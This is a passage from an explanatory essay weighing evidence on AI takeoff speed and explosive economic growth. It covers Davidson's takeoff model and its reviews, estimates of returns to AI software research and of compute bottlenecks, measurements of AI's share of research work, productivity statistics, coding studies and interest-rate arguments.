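| 2 | 33% | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 169% | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

Output growth therefore becomes explosive about two years before AI can do everything. This result depends heavily on the production function. In a version without bottlenecks, Davidson gives half the weight in production to cognitive work. If effective compute grows 100% a year, AI adds 30 percentage points to output growth once it does 60% of that work. Accepting these equations means accepting most of the case for explosive growth, so the simulation adds little independent support.

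The simulation is more useful for checking whether a set of beliefs fits together. Many people expect AI to be worth trillions of dollars decades before it can do every job. This is hard to produce in the model because valuable AI attracts investment and speeds up research, so the remaining technical gap has to be enormous to take decades to close. Davidson found it difficult to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless full automation needed at least 10<sup>38</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms. This conditional conclusion does not depend on knowing the true requirement.

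Davidson also gives about a 15% chance of a takeoff in less than a year even if AI improves continuously, mainly because developers might increase the size of their largest training run very quickly. One company could buy most of a chipmaker's output for a year and train a system with 100 times as much compute as any before it. If the gap were only 100-fold, that increase would close it. Developers who had already scaled up before reaching the 20% level would have less room for such a jump.

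### One number for ability

The model reduces AI's ability to a single quantity, effective compute, but allows for uneven abilities because different tasks need different amounts. Davidson also tried a simpler model with one scale of intelligence, which gave a takeoff of six months to two years. He gave that result less weight because AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others.

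But the model still measures every kind of algorithmic progress on one scale. The reviewer pointed out that a better algorithm can help more when more computing power is available. For example, every thousandfold increase in computing power makes the advantage of transformers, the design behind modern language models, over the older LSTM design about 3.5 times larger. A multiplier fixed at 10<sup>24</sup> operations would therefore understate the gain at 10<sup>36</sup> operations by a factor of about 150. If several more such improvements lie ahead, full automation could come much sooner than the model suggests.

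The reviewer also doubted that efficiency could capture advances such as having a model reason step by step before it answers, which seemed to be a qualitative change. Davidson partly accounts for this by letting AI make up for less training with more time to think. He estimates that this brings full automation forward by about five years. He gives about a 6% chance to a discontinuous jump near human ability, which he defines as more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate arriving at once.

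Davidson's compute-centric model leaves out data. Kannegieter reviewed the work in 2023 and gave five arguments for expecting longer timelines, including one about the quality of training data. Kannegieter doubted that AI-generated data would solve the problem unless they stayed accurate in detail and kept the overall mix of the real data. Davidson replied in the discussion of *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* that the review made many good points. Leaving data out could bias the model's result in either direction, because developers might find better data quickly or struggle for years to collect them.

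### Being able to do a task and doing it

AI might be able to automate a task within a year but not do so for a decade. The simulation omits this delay, so AI automates each task as soon as it is capable enough and there are enough chips to run it.

The reviewer's deeper objection was that progress can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. If putting a new algorithm into service always takes a month, researchers cannot use this week's algorithm to develop next week's. Davidson had suggested that a narrower gap could partly stand in for such delays, but a narrower gap only shortens takeoff and does not limit how fast progress can become, as a fixed delay does.

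Davidson replies that delays should be short where they matter most for the feedback loop. AI research and chip production do not deal directly with the public, so they face fewer regulations and less resistance from customers. He also separates a takeoff in abilities, which he expects to last about three years, from a takeoff in effects. If AI does what its developers intend, he expects about ten years between its use in 20% of economic tasks and in more than 95% of them, because workers will resist replacement and people will be reluctant to hand over important decisions.

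The ten-year figure is more relevant to world output, and it makes the growth rates in the table above look much too early. Those rates could still arrive suddenly if a company kept its best systems for its own research and released them only when they were far better than people, or if very capable AI helped its owners overcome the obstacles to using it.

Workers also change jobs instantly in the model. Davidson concedes that a delay in changing jobs would slow takeoff, but expects it to matter less in AI research than elsewhere. AI might take over all of a truck driver's job at once, while a researcher whose coding is automated can immediately spend more time on other parts of the same job.

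### Testing the forecast

The reviewer compared the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. It was still worth doing, because people can criticise a written model and later compare it with events. The reviewer suggested starting the simulation in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following ten years, and listing surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The 2012 test would be weak, because Davidson had used data from those years to choose some of the inputs.

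The main forecast has barely been tested so far. In 1% of its runs, AI could readily do all cognitive work by September 2025, which did not happen, but that share does not reach 10% until August 2029. The version with the lower training requirement gave a 10% chance of full automation by the start of 2027, which now looks too high.

The ranking of inputs may also be unreliable. Epoch AI describes its sensitivity analysis as "superficial". Changing one input while holding the rest at their best guesses can mislead if that input's effect depends on the others. For instance, the returns to software research should matter more when AI does most of that research than when people do. The reviewer recommended averaging each input's effect over many combinations and examining pairs of inputs together.

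### Letting investment respond to profit

Davidson calls his model's treatment of investment a significant weakness, because companies do not decide how much to spend and their spending automatically speeds up after the wake-up. In *GATE*, a benevolent planner chooses how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, research and ordinary equipment. The planner maximizes the total value of consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. If it expects large gains from AI, it invests more before they arrive, though the extra cost of expanding quickly limits the increase.

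This is a better account of why spending would rise, but the planner differs from real investors. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each further step of automation will need. Real companies do not know this, and they ignore benefits that go to others. *GATE* has one optional setting that makes investors uncertain and lets them learn from results, and another that makes them undervalue research by an amount the user chooses. Without these settings, the simulation is closer to calculating how much the world should invest than to forecasting how much it will.

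*GATE* also lets users choose between two extreme assumptions about displaced workers, that they all move to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the workforce for good. A fixed input such as land can limit growth, as can the energy that very large numbers of chips use and the heat they produce.

*GATE*'s other assumptions are the same as in Davidson's model or just as restrictive. Algorithmic progress is still a single multiplier, data are absent, and the list of human tasks never changes. *GATE* also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which Davidson includes at a preset rate. Greenblatt, who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI, thought it was better than Davidson's model at showing how revenue from AI pays for new chip factories, but found it unclear how *GATE* handled the "thorniest and most important questions". Its more detailed economics does not reduce the uncertainty about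 how compute translates into ability.

### Feedback between kinds of research

Later work by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek concentrates on the feedback itself. The 2023 model already contains a small example, because better chips and better algorithms both add to the effective compute available for AI researchers. Suppose AI does all the cognitive work in both fields and spending stays fixed. If equipment has a weight of 0.3 in chip research and none in software research, progress accelerates when

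$$r_{\text{software}} + 0.7\,r_{\text{chips}} > 1$$

With returns of 0.6 for software and 0.8 for chips, neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they give 1.16, which is enough. Davidson's best guesses of 1.25 and 5.2 give almost 4.9, so the combined loop could still sustain an acceleration if both returns were much lower.

The 2026 paper by the four researchers extends this reasoning to many sectors, including the research outside computing that the 2023 model omits. Its six-year path to a singularity begins with software research already automated, while Davidson's three-year takeoff begins when AI can do only a fifth of cognitive work, so the two figures cover different periods and cannot be added together. Both rely on the same kind of equation for ideas, and both would be wrong if research effort stopped producing progress in the way that equation assumes.

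A condition for acceleration also leaves out production delays. Developers can use a better algorithm on the chips they already own, but better chips have to be manufactured, and a new factory takes two to five years to build. Two economies could therefore meet the same condition but accelerate at very different speeds, depending on whether most of their progress came from software or chips.

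## Measurements of AI research itself

Davidson chose the value of *r* for AI software in his simulation by halving a rough estimate from computer vision. Researchers have since looked for better evidence. They have also tried to measure whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back AI research, and how much of that research is already automated.

### Returns to software research

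If AI does all the research on AI software and the hardware stays fixed, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1. Estimating *r* requires records of how efficient the software was and how much research people put into it. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, is one of the few programs with good records of both, because its developers test proposed changes and estimate how much strength each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research by the number of tests. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is just below 1, but a true value above 1 would not be surprising.

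Erdil and colleagues also estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving program. For these, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured research by counting the people who published relevant work. The median *r* was above 1 in all four fields, but the uncertainty was too large to exclude lower values. Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight, which seems right because a single pair of growth rates can mislead, as it did for Stockfish.

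Some of these figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. Better software adds AI researchers if it lets the same chips run more copies. The vision data instead measure how much computing it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much experience the system needs.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added language models and measured research by the number of published papers. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* But counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections used in language models, which owe a lot to computer vision.

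Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research at a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. They estimate that computing took two thirds of the research budget, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. As continuous growth rates, these are about 1.15 for research effort and 1.1 for software, so *r* is 1.1 / 1.15, about 0.96. This may be too low, because OpenAI also uses ideas from academics, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly.

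*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses figures for several leading AI companies to compare the growth rate of software efficiency with that of research inputs. The ratio is about 1, since both roughly tripled each year.

| Software | Measure of research | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Vision, reinforcement learning, two kinds of solver | Authors | Medians above 1 |
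| Vision, reinforcement learning, language models | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 |
| Language models | Staff and computing power at leading companies | About 1 |

Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, which judged that *r* is probably above 1, also relied on historical data. The estimates in the table support the weaker conclusion that *r* for software is well above the one third that economists find for the whole economy. They are too close to 1 to show whether *r* is above or below it.

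They also come from years when research effort grew a few-fold a year. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a millionfold overnight, the same equation would predict almost instant progress, but Ho and Whitfill point out that the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

### Computing power for experiments

To test an idea, AI researchers usually have to train a model, which takes chips. If computing power has two thirds of the weight in research and σ between computing and labour is 1, extra AI researchers increase only the labour input, which has the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of *r* by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.96 becomes 0.32. All of these values are too low for software to keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

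Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition changes when σ isn't 1. If σ is above 1, *r* only has to exceed 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is below 1, the supply of computing eventually caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, meaning even a fixed number of human researchers would make faster and faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and past software progress doesn't support it.

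They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If computing can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more computing per employee, and they did. Each doubling of pay relative to the price of computing went with about six times as much research computing per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

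But total computing power may be the wrong thing to measure, because companies want to know whether an idea works in their largest models, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Although chips got cheaper, the largest training runs grew so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

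The same data therefore suggest that computing would either hardly limit AI researchers or limit them almost completely. Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right, and neither has good data behind it. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. A different ratio would not change σ if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

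The estimate of 2.58 is also less secure than its standard error of 0.34 suggests. It drops to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. The estimate from the second version stays near or below zero in every check, but this is weak support because the checks all depend on the same sort of guess about research computing.

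Even a σ below 1 could allow a large burst of progress. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, fitting a year's progress into 12 days. The 30-fold figure fits a formula in which labour and computing start with equal weight. If computing has two thirds of the weight, the limit falls to about 8-fold. If σ is also as low as 0.5, the limit is only 1.5-fold.

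In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still described Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive and cited no newer estimate of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, does not model the computing used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

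Software progress may depend on bigger training runs as well as on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and co-authors, who found that training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a company with fixed hardware would gain less from them than the historical *r* implies. But companies may have found such algorithms because they expected to keep scaling up. If they could not get more chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they have.

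### How much research AI does now

OpenAI reported on its own agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

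People presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can manage, so agents may do far less than 46% of all research. The figures also don't measure *r* or σ. To estimate *r*, OpenAI would have to compare research effort with the resulting progress, and to estimate σ, it would have to vary labour and computing separately.

*TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, is more relevant to the question of computing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best human expert on each task. If that held inside a company, choosing experiments this well would be equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips. It would help even if σ were very low, because it saves computing, the scarce input. But one comparison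 at one level of AI labour is not enough to estimate σ, which depends on how much more computing the next doubling of AI labour would save.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Because the models had only one method to match, the test provides little evidence about how they would do on other problems, and it does not measure *r*. The result does cast doubt on treating today's AI systems as extra researchers in the growth equation, since that assumes they can do a researcher's whole job.

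*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. In each, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

AI systems also have trouble judging which projects are worth doing. Anthropic's TASTE test has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model in the original test chose the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people in the field. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models did no better than chance. This need not contradict *TasteVal*, because an AI can check its choice of experiment against the outcome, while in TASTE it must judge work that nobody has done yet.

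### From automated tasks to faster progress

If AI did 46% of what researchers now do, at no cost and without needing checks, researchers could spend all their time on the rest and do about 1.85 times as much work. If computing has two thirds of the weight in research and σ is 1, research effort would rise by only 23%. On the same generous assumptions, the improvement from 23% to 46% between March and October would have raised research effort by about 13%.

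Most measures of AI's contribution count work done. Cunningham and colleagues report that lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about 4-fold, and technical workers surveyed by METR estimated theirs at 1.4- to 2-fold.

Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different.

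Extra work also brings less progress if AI improves only some parts of a system. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one step, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would be fast at first, then slow down until AI could improve the other step too.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) looks for signs of this in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People have contributed deep changes, such as a new training method called Muon that cut the training time by 21%. AI systems have helped with four recent improvements. On a different problem, an AI system beat the best human versions of a piece of chip code by more than 15%. The experts who set that problem said its strategy resembled the best human ones but "executed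 better". AI may therefore be very good at refining known ideas, which are likely to run out sooner than new ones.

Even a large speed-up fades if AI then stops improving. Progress keeps speeding up by itself only if each improvement in AI raises research effort enough to produce a bigger one next.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether this is happening. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Doubling the efficiency of training software adds about 4.5 points to the index. If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

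They compare this with what AI has done so far. Between early 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If productivity rose 4-fold over that time, as Anthropic's staff reported, it rose 9% per point. Doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by about half, too little for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is probably too high. With METR's range of 1.4- to 2-fold, productivity would have risen 2–4% per point.

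The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that software efficiency triples each year, while Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold. With the same growth in research inputs, the tenfold estimate would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point. The staff's figure would then be high enough for acceleration, but METR's would still fall short. The gain per point also seems to be rising, which an average since early 2025 doesn't show. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise concludes that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably getting close with newer systems.

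Even if AI software began to accelerate by itself, world output might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The narrow ones are easier to improve because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct. Broad abilities may depend more on data that are slow to collect. AI could then improve very quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at most of the work that makes up world output.

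## Productivity statistics, workplace studies and market prices

An economy heading for explosive growth should start to look different some time before growth reaches 30% a year. If economists knew which statistics would change first, they could check them now, without settling the values of *r* and σ.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a set of such signs and looked for them in American data. By "singularity" he means growth above 20% a year. His model has two inputs: labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and "information capital" (computers, software and the like), which becomes more productive at a constant rate *h*. If σ between the two is below 1, information capital's share of income shrinks and growth in income per person fades to zero. If σ is above 1, its share rises towards 100%, and the growth of output tends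 towards

$$g_Y = h + s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Output per unit of capital, *Y*/*K*, itself grows at rate *h*, so growth keeps rising. Hanson pointed out in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. In Nordhaus's simulation, with *h* at 10% and σ at 1.25, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years.

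A 2017 revision of the paper sets out seven tests, using data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a rising share of their money on the goods that get cheaper fastest | The share fell slightly | Against |
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and the data cannot show on which side | Unclear |
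| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Against |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | For |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Against |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It did, mostly through software and other intellectual property | For |
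| Productivity speeds up in industries that use computers, because statistics miss how much computers improve | No broad speed-up | Against |

The first test covers 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929. Telecommunications, internet services and similar products gained share as their prices fell, but they were exceptions. Even a strong result would not have pointed to unlimited growth, because in this model such growth can come only from production.

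Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the share keeps rising 0.47 percentage points a year, that happens around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson summarises the published version as five tests against an approaching singularity and two that point to about 2100.

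Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative, and the 2100 date deserves little weight because it comes from extending a straight line, while the process is supposed to speed up. A bigger problem is that the tests are designed to detect computing taking over the economy gradually, over decades. A σ estimated from the machines of 2014 is weak evidence about AI that can do a whole job, and if such AI arrived suddenly, most of these statistics would change only afterwards.

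Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but not between 2050 and 2100. In his later takeoff simulation, world growth is still close to today's rate ten years before AI can do all cognitive work, which supports that judgement. Ordinary growth today is therefore evidence about the next several years, but not much beyond them.

Growth in single industries might give more warning. Manufacturing was growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution noticeably affected GDP. An industry that makes up 1% of output and grows 40% a year adds only 0.4 points to total growth, but if it kept growing at that rate while everything else grew 2% a year, it would be a quarter of the economy in about 11 years. But many small industries grow quickly for a while and then stop.

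### Cheaper computing and slow productivity growth

Computing power has become far cheaper since the 1970s, but productivity growth has not risen to match. The table shows annual productivity growth in the US private nonfarm business sector, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | Output per hour | TFP | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% | −0.7% |
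| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 1.3% | −0.7% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | 0.6% | −0.3% |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% | −0.1% |

One explanation is that weak links limited the gains from computers. Another, from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, is that the benefits come late. A firm that buys a new technology first has to retrain its staff and redesign its work. Statisticians count the hours spent on this but mostly don't count the result as output, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later, when the reorganisation starts to raise output. Brynjolfsson calls this the productivity J-curve. On this account, we should expect disappointing productivity figures in a technology's first years.

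Jones raises the possibility that, because research has been getting less productive, growth might have fallen below 2% without computers, and AI might be the next invention that only keeps growth at 2%.

For computers, I find weak links a more convincing explanation than delay, because firms have had half a century to reorganise around computers. TFP growth did pick up between 2000 and 2007, as the J-curve predicts, but it then fell to less than half that rate. For AI, it is too early to choose between the explanations, because both predict small effects in the first few years. If the problem is delay, productivity should later rise even if AI stops improving, but if it is weak links, AI has to learn the remaining tasks first.

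Nachtrieb (2026), in *Equations of Motion for an Economy*, proposes another sign of a break with the past, an upward curve in official data that have never shown one. In 75 years of American data, electrification, computers and the internet made capital cheaper relative to output, which encouraged firms to buy more of it, but they did not make a dollar of new capital more productive. If AI raised the productivity of new capital by 1% a year, growth would nearly double within about 13 years, the average lifetime of capital in the model.

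### The figures to late 2026

In February 2026, economists disagreed about whether AI had begun to raise productivity. Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson thought it had. Official statisticians had just cut their figure for American jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing, which suggested that each worker was producing more. The economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew 2.2% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024, and that TFP growth fell by almost half. These figures favour Slok's view, though those for 2025 are preliminary and use much less detailed data on capital than those for earlier years.

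The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate was 3.6%. But quarterly figures vary widely, and the first-quarter rate was 0.3%, according to Quartz (2026). Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% over the previous twelve years. This improvement is real, but it began before most firms had any generative AI, and it only returns growth to its long-run average. Output itself rose 2.6% over the year, far below the growth at the start of Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario.

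Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows six of Nordhaus's indicators and uses fixed rules to judge how strongly each one points to a takeoff. Official figures allow a rough update of several tests. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47.3% for capital. If capital's share rose at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096, almost the same date as before. Some of the recent fall in labour's share probably comes from higher profits, since profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose 18.7% in a year. Wider profit margins raise capital's share by this measure even if machines have not replaced any workers.

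The other tests have not turned positive. Capital has grown slightly more slowly than output since 2019, whereas Nordhaus's model requires capital growth to accelerate. TFP growth has recovered from its low after 2007 but is still slower than in the early 2000s.

### Building data centres and using AI

When a company builds an AI data centre, the spending counts as investment in GDP straight away, whether or not anybody finds a good use for the chips. If the company spends 100 billion dollars and 60 billion goes on imported equipment, American GDP rises by 40 billion. Zhao (2025), in *2026 After an Extraordinary 2025*, makes this point about tables in which AI seems to account for much of American growth. Investment adds to growth only while it is increasing, so if companies spent the same amount the next year, the contribution to growth would be zero.

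The use of AI should show up in productivity, and total factor productivity (TFP) is a better guide to it than output per hour, which can rise simply because workers have more equipment. In 2025, the increase in capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points to the growth in output per hour, and TFP contributed 0.8. Hiring Lab compares the slowdown in TFP with software investment, which grew 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024 and which the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats as a proxy for AI adoption. The proxy is loose, since much of that software had nothing to do with AI. Still, the figures are consistent with firms buying a lot of technology but not yet becoming much more efficient with it.

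A more direct estimate starts from the working time that people save. Zacks' *Fresh Insight from FRED Generative "AI" Data*, an investment commentary, puts the saving across all employed American adults at about 2.1% of working time in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 1.4%. If people spent all the extra time saved on equally productive work, output per hour would rise by about 0.7%. This one-off rise would be small enough to be hidden by ordinary revisions to the statistics. The estimate leaves out work that people do better but no faster with AI, and tasks that AI does without human involvement.

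### More code, but not much more software

Programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, so large effects should appear first in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using records of when each developer used AI. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not, and compared the two groups before and after adoption.

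One study compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next few words of code; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone. The number of saved changes to code rose by 40% with the first generation, 140% once developers also had the second, and 180% with all three. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and MIT Sloan reports that releases rose by 30%. IT Brew reports a similar pattern for interactive agents, with increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in proposed changes and 20% in releases.

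Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and take responsibility for releasing it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ between AI and human effort is 0.25, which makes them strong complements and is close to the values that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If writing code has half the weight in producing software and σ is 0.25, writing 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and writing an unlimited amount raises it by 26%. Nearly all of the possible gain has already happened in this example, so further progress has to come from the other half of the work.

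This is some of the best direct evidence for weak links, because it measures the same developers at several stages of production. Its main limitation is the short period it covers. Teams have had little time to change how they review and test software, and AI may take over more of that work too. Developers may also have adopted a tool just before a busy period, which matching cannot fully rule out.

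The number of releases can also rise faster than their total value. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps, so new ones may mostly draw users away from old ones. Even a dramatic change in how programmers work can have little effect on national statistics, because software is only about 2% of American GDP. Even if the 30% were all extra value, the gain would be about 0.6% of GDP.

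### What interest rates imply

Productivity statistics describe the past, while long-term interest rates reflect what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected advanced AI soon, real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high, whether they expected the AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. A simple version of the standard equation is

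$$\text{real rate} = \rho + \theta g + p$$

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person and *p* is the yearly risk of extinction. The value of θ describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth to people as they get richer. Somebody who expects to be ten times richer has little reason to save, and neither does somebody who expects to be dead. Lenders then have to be offered more. Because this works through everybody's saving, it should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI, as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) notes.

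With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no extinction risk, consumption growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If investors were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in 20 years, the real rate on a 30-year bond today would be about 12%. Actual long-term real rates have stayed far below that. Chow and colleagues found that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or investors are badly underestimating it. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds has risen since then, to about 2.5% in 2025, but government borrowing and central-bank policy also affect it.

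The argument is much weaker against moderate probabilities. If investors in the example gave the jump a 30% chance, the 30-year rate would be about 4%, only one percentage point above normal, because the bond would keep its usual value to them in the other 70% of cases. A difference that small is hard to separate from the other things that affect bond rates. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth in the next few decades, but not that they have ruled it out.

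Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The equation assumes that people get less from each extra dollar as they grow richer. But if growth mainly brought new things to buy, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar might be worth more in the future than it is now. People would then want to save for the future, which would hold rates down. The extinction half of the argument has a similar problem, because savings are useful only if the saver survives, and people might plan for the futures in which they do.

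Investors could also be wrong for a long time. A trader who expects explosive growth can bet on higher interest rates, but might wait many years for other investors to agree. If the growth came, the trader would already be rich when the winnings arrived, and if AI caused extinction, the trader would not be alive to collect them.

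## Reviews of the reports by economists

Productivity figures and bond yields are weak evidence about growth in the second half of the century, so a lot depends on the quality of the reasoning in Davidson's 2021 report. Open Philanthropy asked economists and other researchers to review it and published the reviews of those who accepted, several with Davidson's replies.

Davidson links to eight reviews in an appendix. Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner read the final version, while Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel read earlier drafts. Davidson changed the text significantly after some of them had commented, so a few criticisms apply to passages that are no longer in the report. Korinek and Vollrath answered set questions, such as whether 30% growth was the right thing to ask about. Ben Jones and Gaggl commented more freely.

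Unlike a journal's referees, these reviewers could not block publication or insist on changes. Open Philanthropy chose them, and several had already worked on AI and growth. Economists who considered the question too speculative would probably have declined, so the eight reviews cannot show what economists in general think. They are more useful as a check on whether Davidson missed an important argument. When a critic later called some of the reviews strongly negative, Davidson accepted that two reviewers gave explosive growth a much lower probability than he did. He still thought the exchange was worthwhile, because he now understood why they disagreed.

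### Ben Jones on another tenfold rise

Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, had developed the task model of automation with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. He praised Davidson's report as balanced and clear, but called 30% growth "very unlikely" and declined to estimate its probability.

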